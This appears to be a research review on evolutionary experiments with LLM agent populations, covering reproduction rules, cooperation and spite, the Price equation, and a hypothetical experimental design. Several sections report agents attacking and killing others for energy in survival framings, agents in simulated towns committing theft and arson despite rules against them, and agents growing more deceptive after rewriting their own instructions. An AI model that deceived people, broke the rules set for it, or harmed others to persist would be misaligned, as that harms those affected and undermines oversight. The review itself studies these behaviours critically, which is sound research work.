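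The result is weak evidence on whether the resource rule favours cooperation. An agent that approaches a richer one receives resources without the giver doing anything, so the increase in exchange could just as well be an increase in scrounging. When the researchers replaced the evolved group parameters with random ones, net intake stayed close to zero, even though individuals still inherited their wiring and reproduced according to their holdings. With the evolved parameters but random mutations, groups did almost as well as in the full system. Most of the success therefore came from a task score applied to groups.

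### Language models that learn from the richest

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was the first well-known evolutionary experiment on cooperation among LLM agents, and newer models have long since replaced the ones it used. In it, 12 agents play a donation game, each starting with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs the agents, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can't repay a gift directly, but a donor sees what the recipient gave the last time it was the donor and a little of the history behind that.

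After the game, the six richest agents survive and the other six are removed. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores, then write their own strategies. Inheritance is loose because each new agent can draw on six strategies instead of one parent's and decides what to keep. Since survival depends on rank and the population is fixed at 12, reproduction is zero-sum even though gifts increase total resources.

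If every donor always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units. Over ten generations and five runs per model, average holdings rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Cooperation developed in only three of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents in those three runs gave an average of between 50 and 54 percent of their units, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two.

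Under this rule, theory predicts that unconditional generosity will disappear. If two agents each hold 10 units and one gives 5, which is doubled, the donor has 5 and the recipient has 20, and the two then compete for the same six places. A larger multiplier widens that gap. When Vallinder and Hughes changed the multiplier to 1.5 and to 3, each of the three models kept the same pattern. This is consistent with a rule under which total resources don't affect how many agents survive.

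The rise in cooperation among Claude agents needs another explanation, and reputation is one possibility. Under Claude's later strategies, agents gave less to those that had been stingy with others, so a stingy agent could end up poorer than a generous one. Cooperation increased less when donors saw only one step of history instead of three. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that didn't survive. This was true in two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

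The other explanation is that the models changed the strategies when rewriting them. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say they can't rule out this bias, so the experiment doesn't show that the ranking itself selected for cooperation.

In a second version, a donor could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06 percent of encounters and became richer on average, while Gemini agents did it in 14 percent and became much poorer. Among 12 agents, indiscriminate attacks at that ratio should not benefit the attacker, so punishment can help only by changing how others behave. If places depended on shares of the total, the earlier condition would require an attack to destroy more than 11 times the units spent on it.

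### Hundreds of agents that copy success

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each choose an AI model and tell it to be collective or selfish. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote in advance hundreds of strategies for every game and attitude and turned them into code, so the simulation needed no calls to a model.

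The users played one of three games for 20 rounds. In the public goods game, contributions double and the group splits them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, agents harvest a stock that regrows, but the stock disappears permanently if they all harvest heavily at once.

After four games, each user compares its average result with that of a random other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. If i and j are the two results, scaled from 0 to 1, the chance of copying is

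1 / (1 + e^(i − j))

where j belongs to the user whose choices may spread. Equal results give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 0.1 raises it only to 52.5 percent. This is a relative rule in a population of fixed size, so reproduction is zero-sum, although all three games let agents raise the total. Inheritance is partial. The model and attitude pass on, with occasional mutations, but the copier draws a new strategy from the set that fits them.

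The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0 (the worst possible group result) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

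Larger groups did worse in every game, as theory predicts. In the public goods game, a lone contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four and about 3 percent in a group of 64. Group size also changed the scale of competition. The chance that a randomly chosen user had taken part in a given game with the agent was 0.6 percent with groups of four and 12 percent with groups of 64. The comparison therefore combines two changes that work against cooperation, though the smaller return is probably more important.

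Selection worked weakly against the collective attitude in the public goods game. Collective users made up 40 percent of the population, whereas mutation and chance would keep the average at 50 percent if attitude had no effect on results. This agrees with theory, because a contributor loses even in a group of four. Only the common pool game with groups of four favoured the collective attitude.

Even there, the choice of model mattered more than the attitude. Gemini users made up 84 percent of the population, split almost evenly between collective and selfish. In separate tests, Gemini's strategies kept the stock healthy in groups of four, regardless of the mix of attitudes. Counting what agents do is therefore a better measure of cooperation than the attitude named in their prompts.

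Willis and colleagues attribute the survival of collective users in small groups to group selection, since some groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance and do very well. They expected this effect to weaken as users played more games before copying, because luck would average out, but the number of games made little difference. A likelier explanation is that some strategies cooperate only when others do. Changing how strongly results affected copying changed the outcomes, but larger groups still carried the greater risk.

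### Moral types competing for food

*Why Are We Moral?* comes closest to letting LLM agents survive and reproduce on what they gather. Eight agents hunt, collect plants, share, rob and fight in a simulated prehistoric society. Two help everyone (universal), two help those who help them back (reciprocal), two care only for kin, and two are selfish. An instruction in the prompt sets each agent's type.

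Reproduction follows the absolute threshold described earlier. Hunting together brings in food that one agent might not get alone, so the world is positive-sum in resources, and births can add to the population while food lasts. In the baseline runs, the population grew from 8 to about 12. Children inherit their parent's type without mutation, so selection can only change how common the four original types are and can't produce a new one.

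The researchers counted the runs in which each type still had a living member after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden from others | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in a quarter of the runs whether food was plentiful or scarce. The paper describes some of them attacking each other when food ran short, and kin-caring agents attacking selfish ones first. The kin-caring agents did best when food was plentiful and died out when it was scarce. Four runs is a very small sample, but kin-caring agents were also the most frequent survivors in baseline runs with two other language models.

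The paper concludes that selection strongly disfavours selfishness, but that result is at least partly due to how it defines selfishness. Selfish agents are willing to reproduce but give their children no care, and newborns start with so little health that they usually need a parent to feed them. Selfish agents will therefore struggle, however well they do by robbing adults. Similarly, Taylor-Davies and colleagues found that feeding evolved most where infants were least able to look after themselves. A fairer test would give newborns enough to live on, or let selfish agents feed their own children.

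### The missing experiment

These studies with language models change the model, the group size, the multiplier, the food supply or what agents know about each other, but none compares two reproduction rules in the same game. Pilgrim and colleagues changed only the market's payment rules between populations with inherited prompts, but their agents could neither help nor harm one another. Bejjani and colleagues changed how much damage an attack did, but they used small neural networks rather than language models.

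Other experiments with LLM agents lack the reproduction step that the comparison needs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, come close to the right design by crossing rich and scarce resources with altruistic and selfish starting strategies. In their simpler rule-based populations, agents copy the strategies of more successful ones, whereas their LLM agents only read about how others fared and decide for themselves, and those that starve are not replaced. In the Energy Society of Hansen and colleagues, agents can shut down but not reproduce. The survival experiments in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) also let agents starve but not reproduce, which tests how they behave under pressure.

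No published study appears to have varied only the reproduction rule in a population of LLM agents with inherited prompts and measured cooperation or harm. The results from bacteria may not carry over to these agents. A bacterium that makes a siderophore shares it with cheats and cooperators alike, but an LLM agent can refuse to help one that doesn't share. The model that rewrites an agent's prompt may also make the agent more or less generous before selection acts.

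## Checking that selection, not the model or the prompt, produced the behaviour

In a world where agents start with random neural networks and don't learn, any skill that appears later must have evolved. LLM agents, however, start with skills and habits from training on human writing, which covers famines, markets and games. Their prompts also often describe a world in which they can starve. They may hoard, share or attack in the first round, before any agent has reproduced. An experimenter who sees such behaviour therefore has to separate the effects of selection, the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

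### Attacks before any births

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, by Masumori and Ikegami, shows how much behaviour can arise without selection. Its agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and having a child uses 150. A food item gives 50. Agents can give energy to others in view, or kill them and take their energy.

The study covered eight models from 2024 and 2025. With food available and a cap of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less when they attacked more, and GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and seldom shared. The paper graphs these patterns but gives no average rates.

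To test scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They ran the test with the normal prompt and again with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attack, normal prompt | Share, normal prompt | Attack, "game" prompt | Share, "game" prompt |
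|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection can't explain any of these numbers, because an agent with 20 units can't have a child. The differences between models must come from their training. The effect of the extra sentence is less certain. The percentages fit six trials per model with each prompt, so GPT-4o attacked in five trials with one prompt and in one with the other. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

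Masumori and Ikegami did not give the agents a goal of surviving. But the prompt says that an agent dies when its energy drops below zero, states how much energy it takes to produce a child, and mentions that agents can "attack and kill" others for their energy. It also lists each agent's age in "steps survived" and its descendants. Milder words for attacking made little difference in preliminary tests, but the agents could still infer from the rest of the prompt that they were in a struggle for survival.

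In the runs where agents did reproduce, a child received the same instructions as its parent. Agents that saved up before having a child therefore didn't pass that caution on. Without heredity, the population could change in size but couldn't evolve.

### An inherited number with a small effect

In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (2026), Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues gave each of 50 founding agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, a number between −1 and 1. Each child inherited its parent's number with a small random change. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent its own number and its neighbours' numbers, and that a larger difference between two agents made aggression between them more likely.

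The instruction barely worked. Over 135 runs, agents that attacked differed from the agents next to them by 0.645 on average, compared with 0.606 for agents that did something else. This difference had a correlation of 0.024 with attacking, so it explained about 0.06 percent of the variance. The number of neighbours in view had a correlation of 0.46 with attacking and explained about 21 percent.

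The variance here is in whether an agent attacked on a given turn. Attacks were rare, so even a large relative change in their frequency would explain little of this variance. Among agents with at least six others in view, the attack rate was 6.0 percent when the neighbours' numbers were similar and 12.3 percent when they were very different, although the second figure comes from only 219 decisions. A difference of that size could matter over a lifetime. Moroni and colleagues did not test whether agents with certain numbers left more offspring, so their result doesn't rule out selection on the number.

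The model also reacted to the number in an unintended way. Agents attacked neighbours with numbers near −1 at 2.0 percent of opportunities and neighbours with numbers near +1 at 1.35 percent. Moroni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini may associate negative values with threat. If this bias led agents with negative numbers to have fewer offspring, the population's average number would rise. That would be real selection, but it would be caused by the model's response to a minus sign rather than by the food supply. Reversing the signs in half the runs would reveal this effect.

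### The same model under different conditions

Agents can also change their behaviour because their circumstances change. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, by Ivan Pasichnyk, is named after the psychological law that performance peaks at moderate stress. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food, traded and fought on a small grid for up to 60 turns. Pasichnyk raised the upkeep from 2 to 7 units of food per turn and kept the food supply constant.

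| Upkeep | Trades | Attacks | Turns played | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 0.40 |

The paper concludes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure. Total trades do peak there, but they fall at higher pressure partly because agents die. The supply of 24 units per turn could feed 12 agents at an upkeep of 2 but only three at an upkeep of 7, where the game ended after 20 turns. The number of trades per turn at an upkeep of 7 was about twice that at the lowest upkeep, even though fewer agents were alive to trade. Each level except the lowest was also run only once, so the 29 trades could be a fluke.

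No agent could reproduce in these runs and every game started afresh, so any effect of upkeep came from one model responding to hunger. In a world with births, a growing population makes food scarcer, so the same response could make trade rise from one generation to the next, which would look like the evolution of cooperation.

Neighbours can have a similar effect. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Agents had to keep up their energy to stay alive, and a new agent could appear only if the town voted to create one. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but agents had tools for all three. The crime totals for the four single-model towns come from Emergence AI's own summary, *Emergence World*.

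| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| All four models | 3 | 237 |

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the models committed crimes because they had ample time to evolve distinct traits. The models didn't evolve in the biological sense, because no town produced a new agent. The mixed town approved one, but it never appeared. Deaths alone can change the mix of models in a town, but without births there is no inheritance for selection to build on.

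Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents and in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the lower rate to neighbours who were more law-abiding. The mixed-town figure comes from three agents in one representative run, so it is imprecise. But if neighbours have this effect, an agent may become more peaceful as the population around it changes, even though its own prompt stays the same.

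### Agents that rewrite themselves

Agents' instructions can adapt to competition without reproduction. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its actual abilities. The client saw only the agents' claims, and a separate model with access to the profiles counted the false ones. After one session, each agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

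When the prompt neither allowed nor forbade lying, rewriting helped all six models win. The success rate rose from 8 to 44 percent for Qwen3-Max-Preview and from 6 to 48 percent for GPT-5. The share of turns containing a false claim also rose, from 52 to 68 percent for Qwen and from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5. But even before any rewriting, between 84 and 94 percent of sessions contained at least one falsehood.

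Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment doesn't test this, because no agent spreads at another's expense. Every agent leaves exactly one successor, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and all of the change comes from the difference between each agent and its rewritten self. The experiment also had no agents that rewrote their instructions without competing first, so it can't separate how much of the extra lying came from competition and how much from rewriting.

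A population of prompts could drift towards one style without selection, because the model that rewrites them tends to produce that style. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked language models to mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87 percent of the chains, more than 93 percent of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program didn't converge in this way. The speed of the language models' convergence depended on the model and on the wording of the instruction.

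### Five checks

Each of the following checks has one result if selection produced a behaviour and another if it didn't.

| Check | Result if selection is at work | Result if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the reproduction rule from the agents | The behaviour still develops over the generations | The behaviour appears only when the prompt reveals the rule |
| Compare the first generation with later ones | The behaviour starts at the same level under every rule, then changes more than it does with randomly chosen parents | The behaviour is there in the first round, or changes just as much with random parents |
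| Put founders and evolved agents in both the early world and the late one | The two groups behave differently in the same world, and evolved agents outbreed founders in the late world | Both groups behave alike in each world, or they differ but evolved agents have no more offspring |
| Keep the prompts and swap only the reproduction rule | Populations start out alike and then diverge | Populations end up alike, or already differ in the first round |
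| Measure the covariance between the trait and offspring number | It stays on one side of zero when averaged over many births | It averages about zero, and any change comes from rewriting |

Agents in a world with food need to know that eating gives them energy, but the prompt can leave out births and deaths. It should also leave out clues to the reproduction rule, such as a list of descendants. To test for leaks, the experimenter can show the prompt to a fresh copy of the model and ask it to guess what determines who reproduces. Pilgrim and colleagues hid their payment rule and still got opposite results from their two markets. A goal in the prompt can affect behaviour as strongly as a visible rule, as the donations in the Energy Society showed.

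To compare generations, the experimenter should test agents at the same age. Moroni and colleagues found that young agents chose to attack in 5 to 6 percent of their decisions, and agents older than 75 steps in about 2 percent. A population whose average age was rising would therefore seem to be evolving to attack less. The run with random parents, like the neutral condition of Pilgrim and colleagues, should have the same rewriting model and instruction as the main run, and about as many births.

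**Moving agents between worlds** can separate the effects of selection from those of the environment. Biologists call this a reciprocal transplant. Suppose attacks rise from 2 to 10 percent of actions as food runs short. If founders placed in the later world, where food is short, also attack in 10 percent of their actions, scarcity explains the rise. If they attack in 2 percent there while evolved agents attack in 10 percent, the cause is in the inherited prompts. All agents should start with empty memories and have the same neighbours, since Grok's crime rate shows how much neighbours might matter.

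Even then, the prompts may have changed through rewriting alone. To test this, the experimenter can release equal numbers of founders and evolved agents into the late world and count their descendants. Selection should have made the evolved agents better at reproducing there, whereas drift in the rewriting would give them no consistent advantage.

Runs that compare two reproduction rules should use the same founders' prompts, food supply and rewriting instruction, and the number of births should be as close as possible. Reversing the rule halfway through a run is a further test. If selection was responsible, the trait should start to move back, though it may do so slowly if one family has already taken over, because selection then depends on new variation arising.

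### Separating selection from rewriting

The covariance in the last check is the selection term of the Price equation, Cov(w, z), where z is an agent's trait value and w is its number of offspring divided by the population average. The transmission term, E(w·Δz), covers changes that come from the copying process. The two terms add up to the change in the average trait. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is true by definition and doesn't predict what a population will do.

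Suppose four agents share 0, 20, 40 and 60 percent of their food, an average of 30. They leave 2, 1, 1 and 0 offspring, an average of one each. Multiplying each agent's sharing by its w gives 0, 20, 40 and 0, which average 15. Subtracting the original average of 30 gives a covariance of −15, so selection has lowered average sharing by 15 points. If rewriting makes every child share 10 points more than its parent, the children share 10, 10, 30 and 50 percent, an average of 25.

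The table shows this case and three others with the same four parents.

| Offspring of the four agents | Change through rewriting | Selection term | Transmission term | Average sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | +10 each | −15 | +10 | 30 to 25 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | +20 each | −15 | +20 | 30 to 35 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | +10 each | 0 | +10 | 30 to 40 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | none | +15 | 0 | 30 to 45 |

Sharing rises in the last three rows, but selection favours it only in the last one. In the second row, selection works against sharing, but an experimenter who plotted only the averages would conclude that selection favoured it. To calculate the two terms, the program has to record every agent's parent and measure parents and children in the same standard test. For worlds where parents survive alongside their children, *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts each surviving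 parent as one of its own offspring.

One generation of four agents is weak evidence of selection. If a lottery filled the four places, the covariance would be at least 15 points from zero, in either direction, about 27 percent of the time. Gardner therefore uses the expected number of offspring, not the number in one outcome. An experimenter can estimate it by saving the population, running the same generation many times and averaging each agent's offspring. With 100 repeats, the typical error from the lottery falls from about 11 points to about 1. Because repeats are expensive with LLM agents, it may be cheaper to add up the covariance over many generations and compare the total with totals from runs that choose parents at random.

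The covariance also equals the slope of offspring number against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. In the first row the variance is 500 and the slope is −0.03, so an extra 10 points of sharing goes with 0.3 fewer offspring. If one family has taken over and every agent shares to the same degree, the variance and covariance are both zero, even if a more generous agent would have far fewer offspring. An experimenter who finds no selection late in a run should therefore check that the agents still differ in the trait.

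A steady covariance shows that a trait goes with having more offspring, but a correlated trait such as message length may be the cause. To test this, the experimenter can change only the line about sharing in some of the prompts, keep the length the same and count the offspring again.

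## A worked design in which either selfishness or cooperation can win

The experiment in this section is an illustration that nobody has run. It uses 400 LLM agents that share one model and differ only in their prompts. At the start of each generation, the program shuffles them into 100 groups of four and pays each agent a basic income of 100 units. Each agent then makes one choice without knowing what the others do:

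- keep the whole income
- pay 10 units into a group fund, which the program multiplies by r and splits equally among the four members
- pay 10 units to destroy up to 50 units belonging to a groupmate, whom the program picks at random

The program then fills 400 places in the next generation. It reserves a fraction *a* of them for the groups, in equal numbers on average, and fills each group's reserved places in proportion to its members' holdings. It fills the remaining places from one common pool, in proportion to the holdings of all 400 agents. Children inherit a rewritten version of their parent's prompt but none of its money, and the old generation dies. An agent's expected number of offspring is therefore

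own holdings × [a / group average + (1 − a) / population average]

Setting *a* to 1 gives the local competition of the experiment with iron-sharing bacteria, and setting it to 0 gives the global competition.

### The map of predictions

Under the conditions derived earlier, contributing spreads when *a* is below (r − 4)/(r − 1), and destroying spreads when *a* is above two thirds. The table shows which act would spread if a single agent started doing it while all the others kept their income.

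| | a = 0 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.8 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 3 | Neither | Neither | Destroying | Destroying |
| r = 5 | Contributing | Neither | Destroying | Destroying |
| r = 8 | Contributing | Contributing | Destroying | Destroying |

The next table gives the expected offspring of that single agent. An agent that keeps its income expects almost exactly one child.

| Act | a = 0 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.8 | a = 1 |
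|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing, r = 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Contributing, r = 5 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Contributing, r = 8 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Destroying, any r | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

The earlier conditions assume small effects, but giving up 10 units out of 100 is not very small. Under the exact rule, contributing stops spreading at an *a* of 0.27 when r is 5 and 0.61 when r is 8, and destroying starts to spread at an *a* of 0.63. These thresholds leave all twelve cells unchanged.

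Suppose one experimenter runs only the cell with r = 8 and *a* = 0.4. Contributors take over, average holdings rise towards 170 units, and the experimenter reports that evolution makes AI agents cooperative. A second experimenter keeps the same model, prompts and income and changes only *a*, to 0.8, so the program reserves 320 places for the groups instead of 160. Destroyers take over, average holdings fall towards 44 units, and this experimenter reports that evolution makes AI agents destructive. A third experimenter, with r = 3 and *a* = 0.4, finds that agents neither help nor harm each other. All three describe their own runs correctly but draw too general a conclusion from them.

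A researcher can make the same choice implicitly by using a particular mathematical model. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) quotes Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), who point out that the replicator dynamic, the standard equation for evolutionary games, rules out spite. Spite can evolve in their modified version, where selection depends on local outcomes. Using the standard equation is in effect choosing the column where *a* is 0, where destruction never wins.

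### Which actions exist

The table's results also depend on rules it doesn't include. The next table shows how many of the twelve cells favour each act after a single change to the design.

| Change | Contributing | Attacking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Agents can't attack | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Agents can't contribute | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Attackers keep what they take | 0 | 12 | 0 |
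| Rare prompts come in pairs within a group | 7 | 3 | 2 |

If an attacker keeps the 50 units instead of destroying them, it ends up with 140 and expects at least 1.4 children in every cell, while contributing never yields more than 1.1. Theft would therefore win under global competition too, although each theft lowers the total by 10 units. Keeping anything over 10 of the 50 units leaves the attacker richer than an agent that did nothing.

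Letting agents give money away would change little in this design. A gift makes the giver poorer without making the group richer, so giving can't spread among strangers who can't return the gift. If agents met again and could see past choices, gifts could become part of an exchange.

Defence could protect agents even if only some used it. Suppose a shield takes 5 units and blocks any attack. Attacking would stop being worthwhile once roughly 40 percent of agents had shields when *a* is 1, or a little over 20 percent when *a* is 0.8. But agents without shields keep those 5 units, so shields would become rarer as attacks did, and attacks could then return. A world with shields would probably settle into a mixture or a cycle rather than be taken over by destroyers.

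Some published simulations have reached misleading conclusions because their agents lacked an action. In a 2001 model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, each agent carried a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and helped any agent whose tag differed from its own by no more than a certain tolerance. Agents helped in about 74 percent of encounters, and the paper concluded that helping those with similar tags can establish cooperation. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model and noticed that even an agent with zero tolerance had to help agents with exactly its own tag. When they changed "no more than" to "less than", which let such agents refuse, helping fell to zero. It also fell to about 4 percent when copying added slight noise to the tags. The original model had shown only that compulsory help among identical agents can persist.

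Leaving out the option to punish cooperators can also inflate cooperation. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, studied a public goods game whose players could fund institutions that fine others. Most models include fines for players who don't contribute but exclude fines for those who do. Adding fines for contributors lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points even though the players who funded them never became common, so removing an option because few agents use it can change the result.

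The outcome also depended on whether players knew which institutions existed before choosing. When they did, the option to fine contributors no longer threatened cooperation, because a minority paid for punishing free-riders and the rest contributed wherever that punishment was in place. By the paper's formula, about 23 percent of players pay under the default settings, so about 73 percent of the five-player groups have an institution. García and Traulsen recommend letting evolution determine which strategies matter. This is only partly possible with LLM agents, because a prompt can describe any strategy but an agent can act only through its tools.

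When an experiment changes the available actions and another setting together, their effects are hard to separate. In one experiment in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, agents could reproduce but not share or attack. The next experiment restored both actions and also capped the population at 60, so any difference in behavior could be due to the restored actions, the cap, or both.

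### The starting mix of behaviours

The last row of the table of changes concerns who the founders' neighbours are. The design shuffles agents every generation, so an agent with a rare prompt usually meets unrelated agents. If the program instead kept siblings together in pairs, kinship would help contributors and hinder attackers. Contributing would then spread in all three cells that favoured neither act, and would replace destroying where r is 8 and *a* is 0.8.

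The share of founders with each behaviour matters less here, because agents can't react to one another. It matters more when runs are short or when a behaviour is missing at the start. If every founder keeps its income, selection can't favour one behaviour over another until the rewriting model happens to produce a contributor or a destroyer. A cautious model might never write a prompt that tells agents to destroy, and an experimenter could mistake the lack of destroyers for evidence that selection favours peace.

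*Axelrod's metanorms models* explains mathematically how starting conditions affect the outcome of Robert Axelrod's well-known simulation of social norms. Without mutation, a population in which all agents follow the same strategy never changes, so the final outcome depends on the starting conditions. With mutation, the starting conditions eventually stop affecting the outcome, but this can take hundreds of thousands of generations, and an experiment with LLM agents may run for 25.

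Gupta and colleagues tested societies of LLM agents that started out all altruistic, all selfish or half of each. When resources were plentiful, smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little and starved. An experiment that started only with altruists would have underestimated how well those models could survive.

### Write the predictions first

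Before running any LLM agents, the experimenter should write down, for every cell, the act predicted to spread and the expected number of offspring for a single agent performing it. The document should also list the actions, the founders' prompts and the result that would count against each prediction. Someone outside the project should keep a dated copy, because otherwise an experimenter who finds destroyers winning at *a* = 0.4 can easily come up with an explanation afterwards.

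The next step is to run the whole map with simple coded agents that always keep, always contribute or always destroy. This takes seconds and needs no language model. If the coded agents don't match the predictions, there is a mistake in the program or the algebra. If they match but the LLM agents don't, the difference must come from how the model follows or rewrites its prompts, and the checks in the previous section can show which.

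The predictions also show how many runs are needed. Suppose the population starts as half contributors and half keepers, r is 5 and *a* is 0. After 25 generations, selection should have raised the contributors' share to about 63 percent. In a single run, chance would typically move that share by about 12 percentage points in either direction, so one run could easily show contributors declining. Averaging over ten runs reduces the typical chance movement to about 4 points.

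### Sweep across the boundary

The settings should lie on both sides of each predicted boundary, with some close to it. At r = 8, the experimenter could set *a* to 0.4, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.8. Contributing stops spreading at 0.61 and destroying starts at 0.63, so the winner should switch between the two middle settings. A switch there would support the theory far better than a single win for cooperation would. With ten runs of 25 generations per cell, the full map would take 1.2 million choices, so it makes sense to run the fine sweep with coded agents and use LLM agents for a few settings around each boundary.

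*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) shows that a sweep can catch a result that a few short runs miss. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's 1986 model, in which 20 agents can cheat and can give up some of their own payoff to punish cheats they see or agents that let cheats off. Axelrod had run it five times for 100 generations and found that a norm against cheating became established every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

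They then cut both the penalty for letting a cheat off and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, and the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the gain from cheating from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, the opposite of what most people would expect. In the original model, agents gained so little from cheating that it became rare and hard to spot. Agents that didn't punish cheats were then seldom caught, so punishment faded. The larger gain made cheating more frequent, which kept punishment in use.

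The reproduction rule mattered too, although every version favoured agents with higher payoffs. Axelrod gave two offspring to agents at least one standard deviation above the average and none to those at least one below it. When Galan and Izquierdo replaced this with a tournament between randomly chosen pairs, the norm soon collapsed, almost permanently. While nobody cheats, an agent's willingness to punish doesn't affect its payoff, so it can drift, and a noisier rule lets it drift further before cheating returns. They add that Axelrod didn't have the computing power to test so many variations in 1986.

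Even the rule for breaking ties can matter. In the tag model, when agents had two chances to help per generation, they helped 4 percent of the time if an agent survived a tie with a random rival, and 43 percent of the time if a coin toss decided the tie. With three chances, the two rules gave the same result. Soros and colleagues warn that this kind of sensitivity is easy to overlook in worlds that leave the standard for reproduction implicit, as most resource worlds do.

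Every setting should start from the same founders, not from the population left by the previous setting. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes. Researchers set a low fitness penalty for releasing a substance that helped neighbours, waited for organisms to evolve this behaviour, and then raised the penalty. Most populations soon stopped releasing the substance, but some continued. In those populations, the genes for releasing it often overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so mutations could rarely remove one without damaging the other. Generosity could persist in prompts in a similar way if one sentence makes an agent both accurate and generous.

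### Audit the ledger every round

In this design, the total after each round of choices should be

income − payments into funds + r × payments into funds − attack fees − units destroyed

Suppose r is 5, 60 agents contribute and 30 attack, each destroying the full 50 units. Income is 40,000 units. Contributions take out 600 and return 3,000, and attacks remove 300 in fees and 1,500 in damage, which leaves 40,600. If the program reports 40,650, one attack may have taken its fee without doing any damage. The audit should stop the run at the first mismatch, because selection could favour any prompt that triggers the error. It should also check that no balance is negative, that exactly 400 children are born, and that the groups received the right share of places.

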